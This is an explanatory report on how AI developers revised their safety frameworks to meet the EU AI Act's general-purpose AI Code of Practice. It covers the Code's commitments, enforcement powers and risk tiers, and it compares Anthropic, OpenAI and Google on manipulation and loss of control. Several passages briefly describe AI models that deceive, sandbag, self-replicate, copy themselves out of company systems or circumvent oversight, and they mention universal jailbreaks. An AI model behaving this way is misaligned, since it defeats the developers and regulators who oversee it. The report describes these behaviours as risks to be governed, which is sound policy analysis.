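# How AI developers changed their safety frameworks to meet the EU's general-purpose AI Code of Practice

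## What the Code of Practice requires and who signed it

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out how it tests its models for severe risks, such as a biological attack or a cyberattack on a power grid, and what it does about the risks it finds. In most frameworks, the developer defines levels of capability (risk tiers) in advance, tests each new model against them, and promises stronger safeguards, or a halt, once a model reaches the next tier. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are examples, and neither company was legally required to adopt one.

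These voluntary policies left much unspecified. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, summarised outside assessments from the time, which found that almost no company had defined how much risk it would accept, and that fewer than half of the firms in one review reported substantive testing for capabilities linked to biological or cyber terrorism. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, now requires large developers to publish a framework. The European Union acted less directly, through a law that imposes general duties and a voluntary Code of Practice that explains how to meet them.

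### The duties in the AI Act

Part of the EU's AI Act of 2024 covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and which other companies build into their own products. The Act applies to every provider that places such a model on the EU market, whether or not the provider is based in the EU, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms. This reach matters because most of the companies with the largest models are American.

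*Article 53* of the EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with systemic risk have further obligations. The Act uses "systemic risk" to mean a risk of large-scale harm that arises from the capabilities of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). In July 2025, CSET counted GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the models above that threshold.

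Article 55 contains four extra duties. The provider must evaluate its model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. A company could read this broad wording in many ways. For instance, evaluations must follow "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" (activeMind.legal, *Article 55*).

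### How the Code came about

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is meant to narrow those readings. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models, appointed thirteen independent experts to lead the drafting. The work began in July 2024 and included three rounds of consultation, with more than 1,400 participants and over 1,600 written submissions by the Commission's count. The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, where the member states are represented, then confirmed that the Code is an adequate tool for demonstrating compliance.

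The Code has three chapters. The Transparency and Copyright chapters concern all general-purpose models. The Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the few providers whose models carry systemic risk. Below, "the Code" means this third chapter unless the text indicates otherwise.

### The ten commitments

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, arranged the chapter as ten commitments, each with more detailed measures under it. A signatory, meaning a company that has signed the Code, commits to the following:

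1. Write, apply and update a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk. The AI Office receives it without redactions.
2. Identify the systemic risks that a model could pose, always including four that the Code names, and work out scenarios in which each might come about.
3. Analyse each of those risks by testing the model, gathering outside information and estimating how probable and how severe the harm would be. Monitoring continues after release.
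4. Decide, by criteria fixed in the Framework, whether the risks are acceptable, and go ahead with the model only if they are.
5. Put safety mitigations in place that withstand people who try to get round them. Examples are filters on inputs and outputs, and training the model to refuse certain requests.
6. Protect the model against theft, leaks and unauthorised access.
7. Send the AI Office a Model Report on each model, explaining why its systemic risks are acceptable.
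8. Assign responsibility for systemic risk at every level of the company, give the people responsible enough resources, and promote a healthy risk culture.
9. Track serious incidents and report them to the authorities, with a first report due within two to 15 days depending on the harm.
10. Keep records of all this, and publish summaries of the Framework and the Model Reports where necessary.

The first four commitments, together with the mitigations, describe a repeating process. Before a company places a model on the market, it identifies the risks, analyses them and compares the results with its acceptance criteria. If the risks do not meet the criteria, it adds mitigations and starts again from identification. Between these full rounds, it runs lighter tests, often automated, at trigger points chosen in advance, such as a certain amount of training compute or a stage of development.

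Besides describing this loop, the Framework must outline the safeguards that each tier would require, for every risk that has tiers. The company must also estimate when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached so far, and give the assumptions behind the estimate. It must disclose whether outsiders, including governments, have a say in decisions to proceed. The company must approve the Framework at least two weeks before the model reaches the market and send a copy to the AI Office within five business days of approving it. At least once every 12 months after release, it must review whether the Framework is still adequate and whether the company has followed it, and include any lapses and the reasons for them in the review. Each update must include a changelog.

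The Code relies heavily on two terms, both defined in its glossary. "State of the art" means the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond what the industry already accepts as best practice. "Appropriate" means suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. These standards are high on paper, but they are not numerical, and each company is the first to judge whether it meets them. The Code also does not set a maximum acceptable level of risk. CSET notes that providers choose that level themselves. They must choose it in advance, which makes it harder to loosen the criteria just before a release.

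The security commitment comes closer to a fixed minimum. Every signatory must defend its models against at least insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state. Samwald and colleagues describe these outside attackers as a group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million for the operation. Insiders include AI models, which might copy themselves out of the company's systems. A model is exempt if it is less capable than a model that anyone can already download.

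The Code also lets a company skip some steps for a new model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model with acceptable risks. The new model may qualify if it scores no higher than the earlier one on the relevant benchmarks and the company foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm. The steps it can skip include publishing a summary of the Model Report and, in some cases, bringing in external evaluators.

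The publication requirement is the weakest of the transparency rules. Signatories must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and they may remove commercially sensitive material from it. CSET regretted this because it limits outside scrutiny. The AI Office receives the full documents, but everyone else can read only what companies choose or are required to publish, such as Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework.

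### The four specified risks

The second commitment requires every signatory to examine four "specified systemic risks", including any that its own policy did not previously cover. Samwald and colleagues define them as follows.

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks: the model enables attacks or accidents with such materials, for instance because it makes weapons much easier to obtain for people who could not have built them alone.
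- Loss of control: humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible origins include goals that differ from what people intended, deception, and self-replication.
- Cyber offence: the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation: the model enables the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The targets are large populations or decision-makers with much at stake.

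For these four risks, signatories must define measurable risk tiers based on model capabilities. For any other systemic risk, they may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. They must also consider five broad types of risk (public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole) and look for further risks specific to their model. The examples to consider include major accidents, the concentration of power and the welfare of animals and other non-humans.

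### What a signature gives a company

When a company signs the Code, the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether the company adheres to it. Signatories also benefit from "increased trust", according to the European Commission's answers to providers. During the first year, the AI Office treated signatories that had not yet implemented the whole Code as acting in good faith and offered to help them finish. The European Commission's *Article 101* also requires the Commission to consider commitments made under a code of practice when it sets the amount of a fine.

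Signatories may rely on the Code to show that they comply with the Act, but the Commission may still find their case insufficient. The chapter's opening objectives state that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. Under the second paragraph of *Article 55*, regulators presume compliance only for companies that follow European harmonised standards, which are technical standards drawn up at the Commission's request. Descriptions of the Code sometimes miss this. CSET, for example, wrote that signatories enjoy a "presumption of conformity".

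The European Commission says the Code creates no obligations beyond those of the Act, and a company can withdraw its signature at any time. The AI Office will review the text at least every two years, and signatories will then be invited to sign the new version. Article 101 allows fines for breaching the Act or failing to cooperate with the Commission, but not for departing from the Code alone. If a company quietly dropped a commitment, its legal risk would come from Article 55, and the Commission would have to show that the company's remaining measures were not enough to comply with that article.

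A company that does not sign has the same duties under the Act and must show "alternative adequate means of compliance". It has to report its measures to the AI Office and explain why they suffice. The European Commission suggests a gap analysis that compares each measure with the Code. Such companies may also face more requests for information and for access to their models, since the AI Office knows less about how they work. Companies that refuse to sign are therefore still measured against the Code, with more paperwork, so signing adds little burden, which probably explains part of the Code's appeal.

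### Who signed

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the whole Code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists them among 21 companies, many of them smaller firms. A provider with no systemic-risk model and no plans for one can sign the Safety and Security chapter, but must specify which of its models it will apply the chapter to.

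xAI, the developer of Grok, signed the Safety and Security chapter alone. For the purposes of safety frameworks it therefore stands where the others stand, but it has to prove by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

Meta had announced by July 2025 that it would not sign the code, and a year later it still had not, according to Soares (2026), *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot are not on the list of signatories either. But most of the providers for whom the chapter is relevant have signed and are implementing it, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*.

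### Timetable and powers

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, about three weeks after the Code appeared, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025, including the four that CSET listed, have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments in July 2026, postponed the Act's main rules for high-risk AI systems, which are a separate part of the law, but did not change the start date of the Commission's enforcement powers (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

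The Commission, acting through the AI Office, can now request documents and information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a provider to reduce a risk. In serious cases it can request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a company for an intentional or negligent infringement, up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million. Refusing access to a model or supplying misleading information is enough for a fine, even without any other breach. The company has a right to be heard before it is fined, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

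The AI Office has said that it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with providers, and that its formal powers are for cases where those dialogues fall short. It soon used the mildest of these powers. On 24 August 2026, it sent its first formal requests for information, with additional questions on Article 55 for providers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

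The AI Office has a small staff to exercise these powers. A Commission official told Soares in July 2026 that it had 145 employees, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* put the unit that evaluates the most advanced models at 36 people. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, described a further 38 posts as an expansion under way, but Soares reported that they were still a Commission proposal and depended on the EU's 2027 budget. A panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office, which has also appointed Alessandro Abate of Oxford as lead scientific adviser for testing and evaluation.

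That may not be enough. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the organisation Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for the supervision of general-purpose models by 2030. In May 2026, five members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission to complain that resources were not keeping pace with the task. The AI Office and its external evaluators also struggled to get any access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos, in the months before August 2026, The Next Web reported. The Commission can now fine a provider for withholding that access.

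## New compliance documents and revised frameworks

The Code requires a Safety and Security Framework, but most of the large developers already had a voluntary policy on the same subject. Anthropic and OpenAI each kept theirs and wrote a new document for compliance, so their commitments to regulators are separate from their own views of good practice. Google revised its existing framework instead. It has published only this general policy and does not say what part the policy plays in meeting the Code.

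### Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework

Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, 13 days before California's SB 53 took effect. No other major AI company had yet explained how it would comply with the law, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) describes a framework that covers cyberattacks, CBRN threats, and sabotage and loss of control by AI systems. The framework sets out tiers of model capability for these risks and describes the mitigations. It also explains how the company responds to safety incidents and protects its model weights, the numerical parameters that a thief could copy to run the model. Anthropic presented much of this as an evolution of what it had done for years under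 its Responsible Scaling Policy and in its system cards, the test reports it publishes with new models.

The announcement's title names only the Californian law, and its text, much of which argues for a federal standard in the United States, does not mention the EU's Code. However, the document's stated purpose was broader from the start, as Anthropic wrote in December that it would serve as its compliance framework "for SB 53 and other regulatory requirements". In February 2026, in an announcement that MarketNews reposted, the company listed those requirements as SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the codes of practice under the EU AI Act. It said that it addresses them through public documentation "including its Frontier Compliance Framework". Because of the word "including", it is unclear whether the Safety and Security Framework that Anthropic must submit to the AI Office is the same text,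 a longer version of it or a different document.

Anthropic keeps the Frontier Compliance Framework on its trust portal, a website for security and compliance documents, and has changed it at least once. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, maintains a list of companies' safety policies. Longterm Wiki's *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)* includes a copy of that list from 20 March 2026, which gives March 2026 as the date of the version then on the portal.

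The document also appears to have expanded to cover another risk. On 23 July 2026, ten days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, Anthropic described it again on its Transparency Hub, a set of web pages about its safety practices. This description repeats the December list of risks almost word for word and adds harmful manipulation, the only one of the Code's four specified risks missing from that list. The December text may have covered manipulation without the announcement mentioning it, but it is more likely that Anthropic added it later, because the wording is otherwise the same. The addition could date from March or from a later version. The Code requires a changelog with every update, so the AI Office should be able to see when and why Anthropic made the change.

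Anthropic has consistently described its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy as reflecting what it believes best practices should be, even where that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" what regulators require. The words "otherwise differs from" allow the policy to be looser than the law on some points as well as stricter. Anthropic also calls the policy its internal guidebook, so it remains a working document rather than just a statement of ideals.

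Anthropic can revise its voluntary framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, without changing the separate document it wrote for regulators. It has revised the policy often. After version 2.2 in May 2025, METR's *Published company policies* lists version 3.0 in February 2026, two more versions in April and another in May. Version 3.4 (Anthropic, 2026) took effect on 8 July.

### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

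OpenAI published its compliance document on 28 May 2026, almost five months after SB 53 took effect and two months before the Commission could enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. In March, the only OpenAI document on METR's list was the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, which predated the final Code.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states its legal purpose more exactly than Anthropic's announcements do. The 20-page document is the complete framework that SB 53 requires in California, while in the EU it "serves as our publicly available summary of OpenAI's Safety & Security Framework". This confirms that OpenAI has a European framework distinct from the published text.

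OpenAI uses "systemic risk" for both the catastrophic risks of SB 53 and the systemic risks of the AI Act, so that one text can serve both laws. Its definition includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. The document applies to models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to models it uses internally that might circumvent oversight.

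The document follows the Code closely. OpenAI explains how it identifies and analyses risks, how it decides whether they are acceptable and which safeguards it can apply. The document then covers incidents, security, Model Reports, outside experts, responsibilities within the company and how the document is updated. It defines three tiers for each of cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control.

OpenAI's security chapter lists its controls. The company encrypts the weights of unreleased models and may require several people to approve access to them. It screens and trains staff, monitors for unusual activity, and runs models in isolated environments with restricted outgoing connections. Outside auditors certify parts of the programme under general information-security standards. The Code, however, defines its minimum security by the attackers a company must withstand, and OpenAI's text names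 insiders but doesn't specify which outside attackers its controls are meant to stop.

OpenAI's legal department oversees updates, and safety and security staff may also propose them. Material changes go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that legally provides OpenAI's models in the EU. OpenAI promises to publish a changelog, including its reasons, within 30 days of a material change.

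In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law. The compliance document applies the relevant parts of that approach to specific regulatory obligations. The Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently, and it does not depend on legal thresholds of training compute. However, the compliance document still relies on an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI governs deployment, so a regulator who wants to know how the company decides on a release needs to read the voluntary framework too.

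### Google's revised Frontier Safety Framework

Google issued version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework on 22 September 2025, about ten weeks after the Code appeared, and version 3.1 on 17 April 2026. The first two versions date from May 2024 and February 2025.

Google has given no legal reason for either revision. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, attributed version 3.0 to work with experts in industry, academia and government, lessons from applying earlier versions, and evolving best practices. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the text of version 3.1, does not mention the Code. Its closest reference to a law is a link to Anthropic's announcement about SB 53, in a footnote on other companies' frameworks.

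The Framework is based on "Critical Capability Levels", Google's name for its main risk tiers. Each describes the minimum capabilities with which a model could cause severe harm if nobody took countermeasures. Version 3.0 added a level for harmful manipulation and expanded the material on models that resist human control. Google had previously prepared safety cases, which are structured arguments that a risk has fallen to an acceptable level, only for external launches. Version 3.0 extended them to large-scale internal use of models that can greatly accelerate AI research.

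Version 3.1 of Google's framework introduced a lower set of tiers, "Tracked Capability Levels", for harm that is significant but not severe. It also set out Google's risk management in five steps: identify risks, assess them without safeguards, mitigate them, assess the remaining risk, and decide whether it is acceptable. Google added a short description of internal governance and a glossary as well.

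Google now recommends "Security Level 2+" for models that reach its critical levels for CBRN, cyberattacks or manipulation. This builds on the second level of a scale by RAND, an American research organisation. Google adds measures such as background checks, dedicated insider-risk teams and simulated attacks to protect against insiders and well-resourced outsiders who do not work for a state. The Code's security minimum covers the same two groups.

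Even so, Google's written commitment is weaker than the Code's requirement. The Code's minimum applies regardless of a model's risk tier, while Google's recommendation depends on particular capability levels. Google may also accept less than it recommends, for instance if its security matches what other companies apply to similar models. Google says its actual security may often exceed the recommended levels.

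Some of the wording in version 3.1 is very close to the Code's. Google promises to review the Framework at least once a year, and sooner if there are "reasonable grounds to believe" that the Framework's adequacy, or the company's adherence to it, "has been materially undermined". A template that METR derived from the Code contains nearly the same condition. As a signatory, Google must submit a Safety and Security Framework to the AI Office, but it does not say whether version 3.1 is that document, a summary of it or an independent policy. Readers who want to judge Google's compliance have only this general policy to go by.

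### Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Mistral

xAI's Risk Management Framework carries the date of 20 August 2025, six weeks after the Code, in a comparison by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI. xAI may have revised it since. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which draws on evidence up to 3 June 2026, counts xAI among five companies that "published and updated fuller frameworks" as deadlines in the United States and the EU approached. Its panel of experts was not impressed with the result and gave xAI a D for its safety framework. The index objects in particular that no procedure connects a crossed threshold to a decision about deployment, which makes the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

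Microsoft has had a Frontier Governance Framework since 8 February 2025, before the Code appeared. OpenAI later gave its own document the same name, but the two are unrelated. METR still listed the February 2025 version of Microsoft's framework in March 2026. Amazon also has a published framework, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes Amazon, Microsoft and xAI among its twelve companies. It is unclear whether Microsoft has updated its framework since March 2026, or whether Amazon has updated its own since the Code appeared.

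The French developer Mistral is not among METR's twelve, although it signed the whole Code. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave it an F for safety frameworks and urged it to "publish a full safety framework and governance structure". That is a fair complaint about transparency, but it does not prove that Mistral breached the Code, because only signatories with a systemic-risk model have to write a Safety and Security Framework, and even they do not always have to publish a summary.

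### What a document built on the Code contains

The unredacted frameworks are confidential, but a template from METR gives some idea of what one could look like. The *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) takes the perspective of an imaginary developer that has to comply with the Code. METR wrote the first version in April 2025 based on the third draft of the Code, adapted it to the final text in August, and added the requirements of SB 53 in November. Anyone may copy the template, and parts of it are placeholders for a company to fill in.

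The November version has eight parts, which cover risk assessment, mitigations, standards for model evaluations, monitoring after release, Model Reports, responsibility within the company, transparency, and updates to the framework itself. A colour key shows which passages come from the Code or the AI Act, which come from SB 53, and which METR added as examples or good practice.

METR reads the Code as requiring the Framework to describe how the company will meet commitments 2 to 6, from risk identification to security, but not the transparency commitments. METR's template covers those too, so it is longer than a company's own document would need to be.

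The cyber offence section of the August version sets a tier at the point where a model can solve, half of the time, offensive cyber challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company must have security that can stop most malicious attackers from stealing the weights. Before release, it must verify the identity of users who want the advanced cyber capabilities, monitor for misuse, train the model to refuse harmful requests and filter its inputs and outputs. The tier for chemical and biological weapons is stricter, requiring the company to verify that thousands of hours of attempts have not produced a universal jailbreak, a method that gets round the safeguards for any request.

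The template also specifies when to test. In the November version, the imaginary developer runs lighter tests each time effective compute doubles, a measure that also accounts for more efficient training methods. It also tests again after each phase of later training, before more teams get access to the model, and before the model receives new tools.

None of these numbers comes from the Code, which leaves tiers and trigger points to each company. METR warns that its suggested mitigations may not be sufficient for their tiers, and in November it added that it does not consider the template state of the art, although the Code calls for signatories' Frameworks to be. The template is therefore useful mainly as a checklist of subjects and not as a benchmark for how strict a company's answers should be.

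### What the public cannot see

Companies must send the AI Office every Framework and update in full under Measure 1.4, but Measure 10.2 entitles the public to no more than a summary. According to METR's template, a company may leave out of that summary anything that would undermine its safeguards, and it need not publish one if all its models count as "similarly safe or safer". METR noted in its changelog that the final Code had weaker public transparency requirements than the third draft.

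OpenAI's summary document describes safeguards only in general terms, without linking them to tiers as required, and omits the required forecast of when the company will reach a higher tier. The unredacted version may well include both, but only OpenAI and the AI Office can check.

Google publishes slightly more on safeguards because it recommends a security level for each critical capability level. For models beyond the current frontier, however, it may wait to choose specific mitigations until a model reaches the relevant level. It gives no expected dates for reaching those levels.

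Changes are easier to follow in some frameworks than in others. Google's version 3.1 lists six changes from the previous version, but gives only dates for the three earlier versions. The findings of the annual reviews are harder to obtain. OpenAI commits to writing a remediation plan if it finds it has not followed the Code, and Google sends its assessment to internal governance bodies. Neither company promises in its framework to publish the findings, so a lapse that led to no change in the public text could remain unknown outside the company and the AI Office.

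## Wider coverage of risks: harmful manipulation and loss of control

Companies could choose which risks to cover in their voluntary frameworks, but signatories of the Code must always assess four named risks and look for others. Most frameworks already covered weapons and cyberattacks. When the Code appeared, the policies of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did not cover harmful manipulation and covered loss of control only in part, so the published frameworks have changed most on these two risks.

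### How a signatory identifies risks

Commitment 2 and the first appendix of the Code, both reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, explain how a company must identify risks. The company first lists risks that could stem from its model, using the Code's five broad types. It has to consider general research and forecasts, what it knows about this model and similar ones (including near misses), and anything relevant that the AI Office or its scientific panel has told it.

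The company then examines each risk on the list. To count as systemic, a risk should be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale through products that others build on the model. Six further characteristics, such as speed and irreversibility, strengthen the case but are not required. The appendix also lists possible sources of risk: 14 capabilities, 10 propensities (things a model tends to do) and 13 circumstances, such as access to tools or the number of users. If the company finds that a risk is systemic, it must write scenarios for it, analyse it and decide whether it is acceptable.

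The test of whether a risk is specific to frontier capabilities does not apply to the four named risks, so a signatory cannot leave out manipulation on the grounds that older models were persuasive too. It can use that argument for almost any other risk. For example, a company could leave out false content because models have produced it for years. The experts who led the drafting would probably not object, since they asked the Commission to state that the duties cover only risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities".

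The search has so far added little to the Code's four risk categories. OpenAI describes a "holistic risk assessment process" with input from academics, industry bodies and governments, and identifies exactly those four. Anthropic's compliance document covers the same four. Google uses its internal risk taxonomies and outside research, and lists CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation, and a combined domain for misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend) and the automation of AI research.

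*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that most providers scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. Their frameworks concentrated on predefined categories and had no process for detecting new threats. Google and OpenAI have since published their current frameworks, which briefly describe how they look for risks, but neither company explains what evidence would lead it to add a category. A company that adds no categories may still have searched honestly and found nothing more.

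### The four risks before and after the Code

The table compares the documents of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. "Level" and "threshold" are Google's and Anthropic's words for a risk tier.

| Document | CBRN | Cyber offence | Harmful manipulation | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Biological and chemical risks tracked; nuclear and radiological only researched | Tracked | Persuasion no longer tracked | Self-improvement tracked; related behaviours only researched |
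| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Three tiers | Three tiers | Named, without tiers | Three tiers, largely exploratory |
| Google, version 2.0 (February 2025) | Critical level | Critical levels | None | Levels for AI research and for deceptive models |
| Google, version 3.1 (April 2026) | One critical and one lower level | One critical level | One critical level, exploratory | One lower level for stealth; two critical levels for AI research |
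| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 (May 2025) | Thresholds | No threshold | None | Thresholds for automated AI research |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | Two thresholds, chemical and biological only | No threshold | None | Thresholds for misaligned systems and automated research |
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework (as described in July 2026) | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered, together with sabotage |

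OpenAI's voluntary policy does not seem to have changed since April 2025, when the company stopped tracking persuasion. METR still listed the April version in March 2026, and in May 2026 OpenAI called it its "existing" framework. Future AGI (2026), a software vendor, lists sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in tests), autonomous replication and the undermining of safeguards among the policy's categories. OpenAI may have revised the policy since May, but there is no sign that it has resumed tracking persuasion.

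Anthropic's two documents differ on cyber offence as well as on manipulation. The company studies both cybersecurity and election integrity outside its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets no threshold for either.

The table also shows a gap in OpenAI's coverage of CBRN risks. The upper two of its three tiers concern biological and chemical threats, although the Code also names nuclear and radiological risks. OpenAI argues that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and that fissile material and specialised equipment are hard to obtain. These are sensible reasons to prioritise biology but weaker reasons for having no nuclear tier, because the Code's examples of evaluation methods include proxy tests for classified material.

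### Google's threshold for harmful manipulation

Google's only published framework has included a threshold for manipulation since version 3.0. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially" change what people believe and do while they interact with it in certain high-stakes settings, and if this can reasonably be expected to cause severe additional harm. The additional harm is relative to a world without generative AI, so a model can reach the threshold even if competing models are equally manipulative.

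This wording fits the Code quite well. The Code's definition specifically mentions interactions over several turns in which people cannot reasonably detect that someone is influencing them. Google also treats manipulation as misuse, in which someone uses the model's abilities against others, and the Code likewise focuses on what a model enables.

It is less clear that the threshold is measurable, as the Code requires. To test a model against it, an evaluator would have to choose the high-stakes contexts, decide how large a change in belief is substantial, and estimate how much harm would follow if many people changed their minds by that amount. Google settles these questions in its "early warning evaluations", which measure how close a model is to each threshold, and does not publish the answers in the framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) criticised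 the updated frameworks of five companies, including Google, for sometimes lacking quantitative thresholds. Google may well have internal numbers, but outsiders cannot use the published definition to check its conclusions.

Google has only one level for manipulation, without the lower, "tracked" level it has for CBRN risks. Under the framework, a model that reaches no level poses an acceptable risk, so a model with considerable manipulative ability could pass without any specific safeguard as long as Google does not expect severe harm. The Code also requires at least one tier that the model has not reached, so Google would have to define a higher one if one of its models reached the manipulation threshold.

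If a model reaches the threshold, Google would assess the remaining risk before an external release, supported by a safety case, and it recommends Security Level 2+ for the model's weights. Google decided against stricter security because manipulation causes harm more slowly than other threats and society can defend itself. This reasoning is plausible for a propaganda campaign that lasts months, but less convincing for the other target in the Code's definition, someone making a high-stakes decision, who might have only hours to notice the deception.

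Google calls the threshold exploratory, says research on severe manipulation risks is at an early stage, and expects that the threshold may change substantially. Even so, the company has committed to a definition that it must apply to its models.

### Two meanings of manipulation at Anthropic

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has four thresholds, which cover known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research and development in key domains. Anthropic wants to keep the policy focused on the catastrophic risks it considers most important, such as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems".

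The policy treats manipulation as something the model itself might do. Where AI systems have extensive access to sensitive assets, Anthropic recommends that developers show, among other things, that their models lack the propensity to deceive, manipulate or sabotage users. The Code is also concerned with people who use a model to manipulate others. The policy's thresholds would not cover, for example, a model that is honest with its user but writes thousands of personalised messages that mislead voters.

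Anthropic's compliance document is supposed to fill this gap. Anthropic's summary of the document on its Transparency Hub lists harmful manipulation among the risks and mentions a "tiered system for evaluating model capabilities against these risk categories". Read literally, this means that manipulation has tiers, which is more than OpenAI's document offers. However, Anthropic had already used that sentence in December 2025, before it added manipulation to the list, and may have left it unchanged. The summary does not define tiers for any of the risks, so it does not show whether the document meets the Code on this point.

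### OpenAI's case for monitoring after release

OpenAI gives two reasons for treating manipulation differently from its other three risks. It considers the field too new and calls its own approach exploratory. It also believes many of the dangers, such as influence operations, are "best addressed through system level mitigations", for example monitoring after release, rather than through evaluations of the model before release.

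This second argument has some merit. An influence operation consists mostly of messages that would be harmless on their own. The danger comes from the number of accounts, their coordination and the audience they reach, none of which a tester can see when examining one model in isolation. A company that can see many accounts behaving alike can detect the operation much more easily. The Code is partly consistent with this argument, since it lists the number of users and the scale of use as sources of risk and requires monitoring after release.

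The Code requires monitoring after release in addition to the rest of the analysis, so a signatory must still test the model and estimate the risk beforehand. Later monitoring cannot supply evidence for the initial release decision, although experience with earlier models can help.

OpenAI's description of manipulation also makes monitoring look more adequate than it is. Its definitions of cyber offence and CBRN risks follow the Code almost word for word. For manipulation, it keeps the term "strategic distortion" but focuses on influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. It omits the Code's references to high-stakes decision-makers, personalised targeting and long interactions, where monitoring for coordinated accounts would help least. One persuasive conversation with an official may leave no pattern to detect, but testers could measure before release how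 much such conversations change people's views.

The Code requires measurable tiers for manipulation, because its exception for risks that do not suit tiers does not cover the four named risks. OpenAI's chapter on tiers has a heading for manipulation, under which the company writes that "this risk tier is subject to further research", but it does not define a tier. Google uses very similar wording in the note on its own exploratory threshold, but then defines the threshold.

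The novelty of the field does not justify leaving out risk tiers either. According to Future AGI, OpenAI tracked persuasion in its Preparedness Framework before April 2025, when the framework used a four-tier scheme. Persuasion is not identical to harmful manipulation, and OpenAI may have concluded that its old tiers were poor, but it was able to define some. The Code also accepts a qualitative risk estimate such as "moderate" if the company can justify it. Its opening principles call for precaution where science cannot yet fully assess a risk, which suggests that provisional tiers are better than none.

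OpenAI has two better defences. First, the published text is only a summary, so the unredacted framework could contain manipulation tiers. Second, the Code recognises alternative methods that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently. If OpenAI could show that its monitoring prevents manipulation at least as well as tiers and evaluations would, the AI Office might accept the monitoring instead.

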